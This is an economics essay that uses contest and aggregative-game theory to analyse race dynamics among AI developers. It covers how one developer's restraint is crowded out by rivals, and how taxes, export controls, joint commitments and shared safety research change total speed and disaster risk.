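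Kirkegaard's main condition concerns how much a little more effort raises the chance of clearing a performance threshold. When a developer moves from low to high effort, this gain must grow by a larger factor for high thresholds than for low ones. A little extra effort rarely helps a developer clear a high threshold when its effort is low, but it may help when its effort is already high. In symbols, if F(z|x) is the probability that effort x leads to a performance below z, then −∂F/∂x must be strictly log-supermodular, meaning that its logarithm has strictly increasing differences in z and x. Kirkegaard cites earlier authors who knew of no distribution commonly used in economics that violates the weak version of this condition.

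If the condition holds and both developers can produce the same range of performance distributions, though perhaps at different costs, the rival's effort is a strategic complement for the favourite and a strategic substitute for the underdog. If each developer also has a single best reply to every effort of its rival, two policy effects have sure signs, starting from an equilibrium in which both are active. Making the underdog weaker lowers both efforts. Making the favourite stronger raises the favourite's effort, lowers the underdog's, and makes the favourite even more likely to win. Dixit's result on commitment still holds, but only for small departures from the equilibrium.

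In a simple contest at the boundary of the condition, each developer either makes a breakthrough or doesn't, and a coin toss decides the winner if both do or neither does. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a breakthrough, developer 1 wins with probability 1/2 + (p₁ − p₂)/2. The rival's effort doesn't change the gain from raising p₁, so neither developer's best reply depends on the other's effort, even if one is far behind. When the condition fails, the pattern reverses. Kirkegaard gives a contest in which the cross-derivative of developer 1's chance of winning is (x₂ − x₁)/45. This is negative when x₁ > x₂, so efforts are strategic substitutes for the favourite.

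The link between being ahead and seeing complements can also fail when the developers work in different ways, for instance if one's approach has more variable results. Each developer's reply still has at most one peak, but the peak needn't come where the odds of winning are even. Kirkegaard shows that the link holds when one developer's methods are both more productive and more responsive to effort, its prize is at least as large as its rival's, and the two have the same costs of effort.

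The assumption that the prize is fixed also matters. *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010) lets effort shrink the prize, as fighting over land can ruin it. In one example, player 1's effort counts double in the ratio but does 16 times as much damage to the prize. Player 1 therefore holds back and wins only 42 percent of the time. Yet it works harder when its rival does (strategic complements), because more of the damage from its own effort then falls on the rival's expected winnings. The favourite, player 2, then moves first. If racing makes victory less valuable, knowing who is ahead is not enough to predict how each side will respond to the other's effort.

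### Sure signs when replies change direction

The theorems on games of strategic complements assume that a player's best reply never falls when a rival does more, so they don't apply directly here. Economists have found two ways around this.

The first is to show that equilibrium always lies on one side of the peak. Gama and Rietzke (2017), in *Robust Comparative Statics in Contests*, study n identical players, and published the approach in 2019 as *Monotone comparative statics in games with non-monotonic best-replies*. Let x be a player's effort, y the total effort of its rivals and κ(x) its cost. The payoff is

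V·x/(R + x + y) − κ(x),

where R is a positive constant that leaves some chance that nobody wins. The gain from more effort falls with y while x is below y + R, and rises with y while x is above it. When all players choose the same effort, none exceeds the total of its rivals, so every symmetric equilibrium lies where replies fall or stay flat. A falling reply can meet the rising line of symmetric outcomes only once, so there is at most one such equilibrium. A larger prize raises the gain from effort at every y, which by Topkis's theorem shifts the whole reply up and moves the crossing point to a higher effort.

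Gama and Rietzke assume neither differentiability nor concavity. A player's weight in the ratio must rise continuously with effort, costs must not fall as effort rises, though they may jump, and very high efforts must lead to a loss. These conditions don't guarantee that a symmetric equilibrium exists. If one does, each player's effort never falls when the prize grows, and never rises when marginal cost, R or the number of players goes up. The payoff never rises with R or the number of players. If R is zero, the same signs hold for the smallest and largest symmetric equilibria.

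The effect of the prize on payoffs has no sure sign. In an example with two players and falling marginal costs, doubling the prize from 4 to 8 raises each player's effort from 1 to 8 and cuts its payoff from 1 to zero. Total effort can also fall as players enter. In another example with falling marginal costs, it drops from 0.62 with one player to 0.41 with two and 0.32 with five.

Identical players can't represent a leader and a laggard, and the second method removes that restriction. In Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, each player has its own prize value Vᵢ, cost function cᵢ and impact function hᵢ, which turns effort into weight in the ratio. Jensen asks what effort is consistent with a given total, an approach from the theory of games with one total. In the ratio contest with constant costs, if total effort is Q, developer i's share of it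 must be

sᵢ = 1 − cᵢQ/V.

Every share falls as the total, Q, rises, and the shares must add up to 1, so only one value of Q is possible. With two developers, Q = V/(c₁ + c₂). Raising either developer's cost lowers Q, even though one developer's reply slopes up and the other's slopes down.

Jensen proves the general result under three conditions:

- Both hᵢ and cᵢ are strictly increasing and twice continuously differentiable, and hᵢ(0) = 0.
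- If R is positive, the first unit of effort is worthwhile when nobody else competes: Vᵢhᵢ′(0) > R·cᵢ′(0).
- The ratio hᵢ″/hᵢ′ never exceeds cᵢ″/cᵢ′. With constant marginal costs, this means that extra effort has diminishing or constant effects on the player's weight.

There is then exactly one equilibrium. The total weight rises when any player's prize grows or marginal cost falls, or when a new player enters. A player with at least an even chance of winning raises its effort in each case. A player with a lower chance reduces its effort, provided the change doesn't affect it directly.

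Jensen also lists a fall in R, but the sign of its effect seems to depend on another assumption. A fall in R affects a player just as a fall in a rival's effort does, so it gives a favourite less reason to exert effort. If the laggard's effort in the example were fixed at 5, reducing R from 1 to zero would lower the leader's effort from 18.5 to 17.4, and total effort would fall by the same amount.

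A tax of 20 percent on the cost of effort shows the signs at work.

| | No tax | Leader taxed | Laggard taxed | Both taxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort | 22.2 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Laggard's effort | 11.1 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Total effort | 33.3 | 31.3 | 29.4 | 27.8 |

A tax on the laggard alone slows both developers and reduces total effort more than the same tax on the leader does. A government that can tax only its own developers would therefore reduce total effort more if those developers were behind.

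### Less effort can mean more risk

If each unit of effort adds its own danger whoever wins, then by the earlier condition, a slope of −0.25 means the leader's restraint raises risk only if a unit of the laggard's effort is more than four times as dangerous as a unit of the leader's. But each unit the leader gives up also shifts about 1.5 percentage points of the chance of winning from the leader to the laggard. As in the earlier case where the danger depended only on who won, this shift raises risk whenever the laggard is less careful than the leader.

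Haste and carelessness may both matter. Suppose the winner's system causes a disaster with a probability proportional to the effort the winner put into racing: k₁x₁ if the leader wins and k₂x₂ if the laggard does. Overall risk is then

(k₁x₁² + k₂x₂²)/(x₁ + x₂).

Once we include the laggard's reply, risk at the equilibrium changes by k₁ − k₂/4 per unit of the leader's effort, so a small cut by the leader raises risk exactly when k₂ is more than four times k₁. This threshold matches the previous one only because of the costs in this example. Since the laggard puts in half as much effort, its victory must be more than twice as dangerous as the leader's for the cut to raise risk. With equal costs, it would have to be more than three times as dangerous, and as the leader's cost advantage grows, this multiple falls towards 1.5. The further ahead a leader is, the weaker the claim it needs about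 its rival's recklessness to justify refusing to slow down.

For larger cuts, we assume a danger of 0.5 percent per unit of effort for the leader and either 1.5 or 3 percent for the laggard.

| Leader's effort | 22.2 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard's effort | 11.1 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 8 |
| Laggard's chance of winning | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Risk if the laggard's danger is 1.5% per unit | 13.0% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
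| Risk if the laggard's danger is 3% per unit | 18.5% | 21.9% | 23.1% | 19.4% |

With the more dangerous laggard, even a cut of nine tenths leaves risk above its starting level. Risk eventually falls because the laggard slows down once it has little rival effort to beat. That slowdown depends on the ratio, under which a developer with no rival wins with any effort at all. If R were 10, a developer could fail even without a rival, and a laggard left alone would still choose an effort of 12.4.

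Restraint by the laggard is safer. A small cut by the laggard lowers risk by k₂/2 per unit, whatever the value of k₁, because the leader wins more often but also hurries less, and these two effects cancel. Both developers prefer that the laggard move first, and this order also lowers risk for every k₁ and k₂.

The leader might instead try to protect the public by racing so hard that the laggard gives up. This takes an effort of 50, which brings the risk to 50k₁. That is lower than the original risk only if k₂ is more than 9.5 times k₁, so the laggard has to be far more dangerous to justify speeding up than to justify refusing to slow down.

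## Many developers whose efforts crowd each other out

Reversing one developer's scale turns a game of substitutes into one of complements only when there are two developers. If there are three, A, B and C, and A slows down, B and C both have a reason to speed up, but B's extra speed also gives C a reason to slow down. Whether C speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

The theorems on complements describe how the lowest and highest equilibria move. But Roy and Sabarwal (2010) point out in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes* that a game of substitutes with several equilibria has neither a lowest nor a highest one. Suppose each developer has a single best reply and every developer goes at least as fast in one equilibrium as in a second. Each developer's rivals are then at least as fast in the first, so its own best reply can't be faster there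 than in the second, and the two equilibria must be the same.

For example, suppose two developers choose speeds xᵢ and xⱼ, and developer i's payoff is xᵢ(12 − xᵢ/4 − xⱼ), so that a rival's speed cuts into a developer's returns more than its own speed does. Developer i's best reply is 2(12 − xⱼ), or zero if that is negative. In one equilibrium both developers choose a speed of 8, and in two others one chooses 24 and the other stays out. Moving from any of these equilibria to another speeds up one developer and slows down the other.

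We can recover sure signs if each developer cares about its rivals only through one number, such as total speed.

### Replying to a total

A game is aggregative if each player's payoff depends only on its own action and one total of everyone's actions. In *Aggregate comparative statics*, Acemoglu and Jensen (2013) use the term "aggregator" for the rule that produces this total. The aggregator can be a plain sum, or it can apply a different increasing function to each player's action before adding them, so one developer's speed can count for more than another's. Their examples include quantity competition, patent races, contests and the private supply of public goods.

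A developer's best reply is usually defined as its best speed given its rivals' speeds. In an aggregative game, we can instead fix the total of all developers' speeds at X and find each speed s that is a best reply when the rivals' speeds add up to X − s. Acemoglu and Jensen call the mapping from X to these speeds the developer's backward reply correspondence, and trace the idea to Reinhard Selten's 1970 work. X is an equilibrium total if backward replies to it, one from each developer, add up to X. This leaves one equation to study, however many developers there are.

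Let developer i's payoff be

xᵢ(v − X) − cxᵢ,

where X is total speed, and let v − c = 60. At the best speed, 60 − X − xᵢ = 0, so the backward reply is 60 − X. With five developers, X = 5(60 − X), which gives a total of 50 and a speed of 10 for each.

Now suppose one developer commits to a speed of 9 instead of 10. The combined speed Y of the other four satisfies Y = 4(60 − 9 − Y), so Y is 40.8 and each goes at 10.2. They replace 0.8 of the unit the first developer gave up, and total speed falls by 0.2. In general, m rivals replace m/(m + 1) of the unit, which is half with one rival and approaches all of it as m grows.

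The four rivals' combined reply is smaller than the sum of their separate replies, because each rival also holds back in response to the other three speeding up. Each rival's ordinary best reply has a slope of −1/2, so adding the separate replies would give two units for each unit withdrawn and wrongly imply that the race gets faster overall.

Because total speed falls only slightly when the committed developer slows down, the effect on risk depends heavily on which developers are more dangerous. If risk is a weighted sum of speeds, the slowdown raises risk when a unit of rival speed is more than (m + 1)/m times as dangerous as a unit of the committed developer's speed, where m is the number of rivals. This threshold is 2 with one rival and 1.25 with four. For example, if four rivals are each 1.5 times as dangerous per unit of speed, a cut of 1 by the committed developer removes 1 unit of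 danger, but the rivals together speed up by 0.8 and add 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units.

A joint commitment works better than a cut by one developer, because more developers slow down and fewer are left to speed up in response. In the table, which starts from the same five-developer race, each participant cuts its speed by 1.

| Developers that cut by 1 | Speed the others add | Fall in total speed | Danger ratio above which risk rises |
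|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | none |

The fifth developer to join reduces total speed by more than the first four together. It also has a strong reason to stay out, since it gains most from the other four's restraint by going faster.

### Two conditions and what each guarantees

Acemoglu and Jensen's first set of results requires only substitutes. Write the payoff as Π(xᵢ, X), where the first argument is the developer's own speed and the second is total speed. A developer's own speed enters both, so its marginal payoff is Π₁ + Π₂. A rival's speed enters only the total. If the total is a plain sum, speeds are therefore substitutes when

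Π₁₂ + Π₂₂ ≤ 0.

In the linear example, Π₁₂ is −1 and Π₂₂ is zero, so the condition holds.

Suppose a change, such as a subsidy to one company, raises one developer's marginal payoff from speed and leaves the others' payoff functions unchanged. Acemoglu and Jensen prove that this developer's smallest and largest equilibrium speeds rise or stay the same, and that the corresponding totals of the others' speeds fall or stay the same. The result holds even if payoffs are not concave or speeds come in discrete steps. To prove it, they first take the favoured developer's speed as given and show that the others' total is lower when that speed is higher. The game can then be treated as one between the favoured developer and a single opponent whose speed is the others' total, and reversing the scale for one of them turns it into a game of strategic complements, as it does with two developers.

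This theorem doesn't cover the sum of everyone's speeds. Acemoglu and Jensen handle that sum in what they call nice games, where payoffs are smooth and a zero marginal payoff always marks a maximum. Speeds need not be substitutes in these games, but an extra condition called local solvability must hold. It requires the formula for a developer's marginal payoff to have a nonzero slope in the developer's own speed, with the total held fixed, wherever the marginal payoff is zero. A small change in the total then leads to exactly one nearby backward reply.

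The definition of a nice game also requires a developer's marginal payoff to be zero when its best choice is at the edge of its range. This often fails in a race, where a developer may stay out because the first unit of speed would lose money. A stronger version of local solvability makes this requirement unnecessary. Under this version, wherever the marginal payoff is zero, it must fall as the developer's own speed rises with the total held fixed. Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2019), in *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory*, use a closely related condition and show that it makes the slope of every reply greater than −1, so no developer reacts by more than the change it is reacting to.

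Under these conditions, a change that raises some developers' marginal payoffs from speed, and lowers nobody's, raises the smallest and largest equilibrium totals or leaves them unchanged. When the sum of backward replies is plotted against the total, the curve is continuous, starts on or above the 45-degree line and ends on or below it. Each point where the curve meets the line is an equilibrium. Such a change lifts the curve, so the first and last of these points move right or stay where they are.

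The same method applies when one developer commits to a speed. That speed enters the sum as a constant, so lowering it lowers the curve, and total speed falls. If speeds are also substitutes, each rival's backward reply rises as the total falls, so no rival slows down. Rivals replace some of the lost speed but never all of it, whatever the exact shape of the curves.

The size of the replacement depends on the slopes. If each of m rivals has a reply with slope −r, then each adds k = r/(1 − r) for every unit the total falls. Together they replace mk/(1 + mk) of the original cut. At r = 0.5, k is 1, as in the linear example. At r = 0.2, k is 0.25, so four rivals replace half the cut. A critic who expects almost complete replacement must therefore believe that replies are steep or that there are many rivals.

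### When total speed moves the wrong way

Acemoglu and Jensen warn that aggregative games don't always have intuitive comparative statics. When one firm's costs fall, it has a direct reason to produce more, but its rivals' responses can outweigh this and lower both its output and total output.

The earlier example with speeds of 24, 8 and zero shows a similar reversal. The speeds are substitutes, but with total speed held fixed, a developer's marginal payoff rises by half a unit for each unit of its own speed. B's best reply has a slope of −2, so if A commits to a speed of 7 instead of 8, B speeds up from 8 to 10 and total speed rises from 16 to 17.

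A government tax of 1 per unit on A's speed also shifts the equilibrium near 8 in an unexpected direction, raising A's speed to 8.67 and lowering B's to 6.67. This doesn't contradict the theorem on substitutes, which covers only A's smallest and largest equilibrium speeds. The tax lowers the largest from 24 to 22 and leaves the smallest at zero. The equilibrium near 8 is also unstable.

When A races alone at 24 in equilibrium, a moderate commitment to slow down works well. If A cuts its speed to 12, B still stays out, so total speed halves. But if A cuts to 6, B enters at 12 and the total is 18. If A stops altogether, B races alone at 24. For a public concerned with total speed, the safest commitment is therefore the slowest one that keeps B out.

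### A new developer

When efforts are substitutes, an entrant lowers or leaves unchanged the smallest and largest totals of the existing developers' speeds. In the race with a payoff of xᵢ(60 − X), a sixth developer reduces the five incumbents' total from 50 to 42.9 and adds 8.6 of its own, so overall speed rises to 51.4.

The rise in total speed after entry follows from the stronger version of local solvability, and substitutes alone don't guarantee it. In the example where replies have a slope of −2, a lone developer goes at 24, but the total can fall to 16 after a second one enters. Even when entry raises total speed, risk can fall if the entrant is careful and displaces reckless incumbents. The theorems also cover only entrants that bring their own resources, not the division of a fixed stock of chips among more companies.

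Restraint by one developer can attract an entrant. Suppose taking part in the linear race has a fixed cost of 100. Five developers at speed 10 each earn 100 before this cost, so they break even. If one leaves, the other four speed up to 12 and each earn 144 before the cost. A replacement can then enter and break even, and total speed returns from 48 to 50.

Anderson and colleagues prove a general version of this for markets with free entry, where small firms enter or leave until the last one breaks even. The total settles at the level where a small firm breaks even, and changes at a large firm don't affect that level. A merger or a cost change at a large firm therefore alters the total at first, but entry or exit later undoes the effect completely.

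Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer's slowdown wouldn't reduce total speed in the long run, though it could still delay progress while newcomers caught up. But frontier developers aren't a fringe of tiny firms. In the example, if one developer cuts its speed from 10 to 5 instead of leaving, an entrant would earn only 84, so it would stay out and total speed would remain at 49.

### Policies that reach several developers

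A policy that reaches several developers at once has two opposing effects on each of them. A tax on speed, for example, gives each developer a direct reason to slow down, but it also slows their rivals, which is a reason to speed up. Roy and Sabarwal study when the direct effect outweighs the indirect one for every developer, without assuming that each responds only to an aggregate of the others' efforts.

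A tax that lowers every developer's best reply can make some developers faster, but not all of them. If all of them sped up, each would face the tax and faster rivals, and both are reasons to slow down.

To rule that out, Roy and Sabarwal compare the direct effect on each developer with the effect of its rivals' first response. If fᵢ is developer i's payoff and t is a policy that encourages higher actions, every action rises for a small increase in t when, for every i,

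fᵢ,ᵢₜ + Σ fᵢ,ᵢⱼ · (−fⱼ,ⱼₜ/fⱼ,ⱼⱼ) > 0.

Subscripts after the comma denote derivatives. The first term is the direct effect, and the sum runs over i's rivals. In the sum, the ratio measures how much rival j raises its action at first, and fᵢ,ᵢⱼ measures how much that discourages i.

In their example, the government divides a subsidy between two firms with the same cost. Both expand only if each firm's share is between a third and two-thirds. A firm that receives less than a third shrinks, because its rival's expansion outweighs its own subsidy. By the same calculation, if two developers are taxed, one that pays less than a third of the tax speeds up.

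In the linear race with n developers, the one-total method implies that a developer slows down exactly when its tax per unit exceeds the sum of all the tax rates divided by n + 1. Suppose four of five developers pay 6 per unit and the fifth, in a more lenient country, pays 3. The threshold is 27/6 = 4.5, so the four slow from 10 to 8.5, while the fifth speeds up from 10 to 11.5 despite its tax. Total speed still falls, from 50 to 45.5.

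Roy and Sabarwal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can miss effects when there are many players. If all five developers pay 6, the first response of four rivals appears to outweigh the direct effect, so the condition fails. Yet every developer slows down by 1, because the rivals end up slowing by less than they did in their first response.

The condition does settle another of their examples, a tournament in which players who succeed share a reward equally. Each of three players chooses its chance of success x at a cost of cx²/2. A slightly larger reward makes all three try harder, even if their costs differ, as long as nobody is certain to succeed. With a reward of 1 and c equal to 1, 2 and 4, their chances are 80, 28 and 13 percent. A reward of 1.1 raises these to 88, 29 and 14 percent. In a contest with exactly one winner, a larger reward may not speed up the weakest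 player.

### Safety research that everyone can use

Crowding out also affects efforts to make AI safer. Suppose developers publish safety research that helps all of them equally. If developer i contributes sᵢ and the total is S, its payoff is

B(S) − csᵢ.

Each additional unit of research is worth less than the one before. Let B′(S) = 24 − S and c = 12, so every developer wants a total of 12 and will contribute whatever is missing. Any division of 12 among the developers is an equilibrium. Suppose four developers start with 3 each, and one of them, A, then commits to a different amount.

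| A's contribution | 3 | 5 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The others' total | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total research | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 |

Each extra unit from A leads the others to withdraw one unit in total, until A supplies more than all four would have supplied together. Replies have a slope of exactly −1. Local solvability fails because the marginal payoff, B′(S) − c, doesn't depend on a developer's own contribution once the total is fixed. Acemoglu and Jensen cover this case with a weaker condition, which allows the marginal payoff to stay flat but not to rise as a developer's own contribution grows with the total held fixed. The total then can't fall when contributing becomes more attractive, but a developer's commitment may leave it unchanged.

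A's commitment to 5 in effect transfers 24 to its rivals, who spend that much less on research. Each developer would rather commit to contribute nothing and let the others supply all 12. All four would gain if the total were higher, because another unit costs 12 and brings each of them a benefit of nearly 12. Their joint payoff is highest at a total of 21.

Changing a developer's costs works better than relying on its generosity. If an outside funder pays A 2 for each unit of research, A wants a total of 14 and does all of it, while the others stop. A's research rises by 11 but the total rises by only 2, so an observer who looked only at A would greatly overestimate the subsidy's effect.

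Economists developed this theory for charities and other privately provided public goods. Its best-known result is Peter Warr's 1983 finding that moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total supply unchanged (reviewed in Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, 2020). Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended this result in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). The result holds only if the same people contribute before and after the transfer.

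In this theory, contributors have limited budgets, so when one contributes another unit, the other usually cuts back by less than a unit. Suppose two labs each have a budget of 30 to divide between their own business and shared safety research, and each lab's payoff is its business spending multiplied by total research. Each contributes 10, for a total of 20. If one commits to 11, the other cuts to 9.5, which offsets half of the increase.

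But if a funder moves 5 from one lab's budget to the other's, the contributions become 5 and 15, and the total stays at 20. Each contributor's preferred total depends on its own budget plus what the others supply. When we add these conditions across contributors, only the sum of the budgets remains, so the total doesn't depend on how the budgets are split. A transfer of 12 does change the total, because the poorer lab stops contributing and the richer one supplies 21.

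The same reasoning applies to a government that taxes contributors to pay for its own research. According to *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of university lecture notes, government provision has no effect as long as private provision continues. A subsidy also has no effect if the government pays for it by cutting its own provision. A public safety institute funded by taxing developers would add to the total only once it had replaced all their contributions.

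In the laboratory experiment reported in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni found that taxing participants to fund a public good reduced their voluntary contributions by less than the theory of complete crowding out predicts. Andreoni took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing.

AI developers may have such a benefit too, since a company's safety research often fits its own systems best. Suppose each developer in the first example gets an extra 3sᵢ − sᵢ²/2 from its own research. Each still contributes 3, but if A adds a unit, the other three now withdraw only 0.75 in total. Crowding out is therefore strongest for general research that any developer can use and weaker for research on a company's own models.

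*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the neutrality result also depends on contributors ignoring how their decisions affect relative prices. A large lab would violate this assumption if it recognised that hiring more safety researchers would raise their pay.

Developers that contribute nothing to safety research can sometimes make everyone better off by paying one that does, a result Faias and colleagues credit to Cornes and Sandler (2000). Suppose one lab has a budget of 40 and three have 16 each, with payoffs as in the budget example. The large lab spends 20 on safety research and the small ones spend nothing. If each small lab gives 1 to the large lab, research rises to 21.5 and each small lab's payoff rises from 320 to 322.5. But if only one small lab gives, research rises to 20.5 and that lab's payoff falls to 307.5. The three would therefore need a binding agreement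 to pay together.

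## Two rivals who share one risk of disaster

Crowding out is easier to analyse with only two developers, because reversing the scale for one developer's speed turns their game into one of complements. This method, which Vives and Vravosinos credit to a 1990 paper by Vives, gives sure signs for the effects of policies that hit one developer, such as export controls on chips. Whether the two speeds are substitutes depends on the payoffs. If both developers would suffer from the same disaster, it depends largely on how the risk rises with their total speed.

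### Measuring slowness instead of speed

In the earlier substitutes game, A's payoff is 12a − a² − ab, B's is the mirror image, and both choose a speed of 4 in equilibrium. Speeds run from 0 to 6, so we can describe B's action by its slowness, z = 6 − b. When A speeds up, B wants a higher z, and when z rises, A wants to speed up. The cross-derivative changes from −1 to +1 in both payoffs, so the game is supermodular and the theorems about its lowest and highest equilibria apply.

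Suppose A's government restricts chip exports to B's country. The restriction lowers B's marginal gain from speed, or equivalently raises its marginal gain from slowness, and does not change A's payoff function. In the lowest and highest equilibria, B therefore slows down or stays at the same speed, and A speeds up or stays at the same speed. This is true for any payoffs that make the speeds substitutes. If the restriction cuts the value of progress to B from 12 to 9 per unit of speed, B slows from 4 to 2 and A speeds up from 4 to 5.

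The controls' effect on total speed has no sure sign. In the first example, the total falls from 8 to 7. But suppose A's payoff is a(6 − a/4 − b) and B's is b(20 − 2b − a), so both again start at a speed of 4. If the controls lower the 20 to 18, B slows to 3 and A speeds up to 6, so the total rises to 9. Risk can rise even when total speed falls. In the first example, A speeds up by half a unit for each unit B slows down, so the controls raise risk if a unit of A's speed is more than twice as dangerous as a unit of B's.

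The effect of a change that favours both developers has no sure sign either, as with the subsidies in Loury's race. If cheaper chips raise the value of progress from 12 to 15 for both, both speed up to 5. If they raise it to 15 for A but only to 13 for B, A speeds up to 5.67 and B slows to 3.67.

When each developer is harmed by the other's speed and speeds are complements, both prefer the slowest equilibrium. When speeds are substitutes, they disagree. A prefers the equilibrium in which A is fastest and B is slowest, and B prefers the opposite. In the earlier game with equilibria at 24 and zero, the developer that races alone earns 144 and the other earns nothing.

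The method fails with three developers whose speeds are all substitutes, but it works if two of them are allies against the third. Each ally speeds up when the other does, while an ally and the rival each slow down when the other speeds up. Only the two pairs that include the rival are then substitutes, and reversing the scale for the rival's speed turns both into complements.

### Choosing the order after finding the equilibria

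Measuring B by its slowness raises the question of how much freedom a modeller has in ordering the actions. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, warns that if the modeller can choose the order after finding the equilibria, every game with at least two equilibria in which nobody randomises counts as a game of complements.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each go fast or slowly, and each wants to go fast only if both others go slowly. There are three equilibria, each with one fast developer. The developers' choices are not strategic complements, whichever speed we count as higher for each developer. Echenique's method instead ranks whole outcomes. It can place "only A is fast" at the bottom and "only B is fast" at the top, with the other six outcomes between them and unranked against each other. Every step up this ranking starts at the bottom or ends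 at the top. Both of those outcomes are equilibria, so the developers' best replies to each are the speeds they already chose, and a step up never lowers their replies.

The game now formally has strategic complements, but we learn almost nothing about it from the theorems. They imply that the developers will end up between the lowest and highest equilibria, and all eight outcomes lie in that range.

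For a finite game with one equilibrium and unique best replies, Echenique proves that a suitable order exists exactly when repeated best replies never cycle. A game between an inspector and a developer can fail this test. If the developer cheats, the inspector visits. The developer then stops cheating, the inspector stops visiting, and the developer cheats again.

A prediction about policy limits the choice of order. Suppose the equilibrium is e before a policy and e′ after it, and that one round of best replies from some other outcome leads to e′ before the policy and to e after it. In any order where the policy raises every reply, e must rank at least as high as e′, so the move from e to e′ can't be an increase. Echenique concludes that complementarity is useful only together with other information about a game. The export-control result has such information, because "faster" and "slower"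 have a meaning before anyone solves the model.

### How the risk curve fixes the reply

Let each developer i earn xᵢS(X), where X is total speed and S(X) is the chance that no disaster happens. Each developer gains in proportion to its own speed if all goes well and gets nothing otherwise. The logarithm of the payoff is

ln xᵢ + ln S(X).

The rival's speed appears only in the last term. If ln S is concave, the payoff's logarithm has decreasing differences in the two speeds, so speeds are strategic substitutes. If ln S is convex, speeds are strategic complements. If ln S is linear, neither developer's best speed depends on the other's.

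Economists call S log-concave if ln S is concave, and log-convex if ln S is convex. In the log-concave case, each extra unit of speed removes a larger percentage of the remaining chance of safety than the unit before. Let h(X) = −S′(X)/S(X) be that percentage loss for a very small increase in speed, per unit of speed. A developer's best speed satisfies 1/xᵢ = h(X), and the slope of its reply is

−h′ / (h′ + 1/xᵢ²).

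For S = exp(−X²/2), h = X and h′ = 1. Both developers choose a speed of 0.71, where 1/xᵢ² = 2, so the slope is −1/3. The table compares this curve with two others and shows what happens when A commits to half its equilibrium speed.

| Chance of no disaster | exp(−X²/2) | exp(−X) | (1 + X)⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of ln S | Concave | Straight | Convex |
| Each developer's speed | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
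| Slope of the reply | −1/3 | 0 | +1/2 |
| B's speed after A halves its own | 0.84 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Chance of disaster before | 63% | 86% | 96% |
| Chance of disaster after | 51% | 78% | 91% |

With exp(−kX), each developer chooses 1/k, and the slope is zero for any k.

Risk falls in all three cases, and this effect has a sure sign. Suppose B chooses the total speed X, given A's speed a, so that B's payoff is (X − a)S(X). Raising X makes B less likely to benefit from what it has built. When A goes faster, B's own share of any given total is smaller, so B loses less from the extra danger. The cross-derivative of B's payoff in X and a is −S′(X), which is positive whenever speed is dangerous. By Topkis's theorem, B's best total never falls when A speeds up, so A's restraint never raises it. B may replace some of the speed that A gives up, but never more than all of it, whatever the shape of S.

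In a disaster, a developer may also lose some amount C beyond its gains from speed. Its payoff is then (xᵢ + C)S(X) − C, and the sign of the reply's slope still depends only on the shape of ln S. With the first curve and C = 0.5, both developers slow from 0.71 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 63 to 39 percent. The reply's slope steepens from −1/3 to −1/2, so developers with more to lose from a disaster also make up more of the speed a rival gives up.

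B may be more dangerous than A per unit of speed. If B knows this, it goes more slowly, because its speed puts more of its own gains at risk. We can then measure both speeds in units of danger, and by the argument about the total, A's restraint still can't raise risk. This guarantee fails if B underestimates its danger. Suppose B believes that a unit of its speed is as dangerous as a unit of A's. With a slope of −1/3, B speeds up by a third of a unit for each unit A cuts, so a small cut by A raises the true risk if B is more than three times as dangerous as it believes. Under these payoffs, restraint can therefore backfire only if the rival misjudges or ignores its own danger.

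### Why risk might have one shape or another

The straight-line case fits a world in which each developer's chance of avoiding disaster depends only on its own speed and the developers' accidents are independent, so the overall chance of safety is the product of their individual chances. Log-concave risk fits a world in which the same emergency teams or regulators watch both developers, and each increase in total speed leaves those teams or regulators less able to cope with the next.

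Uncertainty about the technology leads to the log-convex case. Suppose S is exp(−kX), but nobody knows k. If k follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 3 and a variance of 3, the average of exp(−kX) is (1 + X)⁻³. This average is log-convex, as it is for any distribution of k unless k is certain.

This is because developers collect their gains only if they survive. If a rival goes fast and no disaster follows, the technology was probably fairly safe, so a developer planning for the cases where it will collect puts more weight on low values of k. In this example, the average k is 3 at the outset but 1 among the cases where both developers survive a total speed of 2. A shared risk of disaster can therefore make speeds complements even though no developer fears being left behind.

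### Costs that developers pay even after a disaster

If we read S(X) as a price that falls with total output, xᵢS(X) is the revenue of a firm that chooses how much to sell. Economists call this model Cournot competition. *Cournot Oligopoly and the Theory of Supermodular Games* (Amir, 1996) uses Milgrom and Shannon's ordinal theory to find conditions under which profits in a Cournot market are log-supermodular in the firms' outputs. It also explains why economists regard falling replies as typical once production is costly.

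Costs matter because a developer pays for its chips and staff whether or not disaster strikes. The payoff becomes xᵢS(X) − cxᵢ, and its logarithm no longer separates into two terms. Using the condition for the best speed, we can write the cross-derivative at that speed as

xᵢS·(ln S)″ − c·h.

The first part has the same sign as the curvature of ln S. The second is negative whenever speed is costly, because when a rival speeds up, the expected gain from a unit of speed shrinks while its cost stays the same. Costs therefore make the rivals' speeds stronger substitutes when ln S is concave, and turn them into substitutes when ln S is linear.

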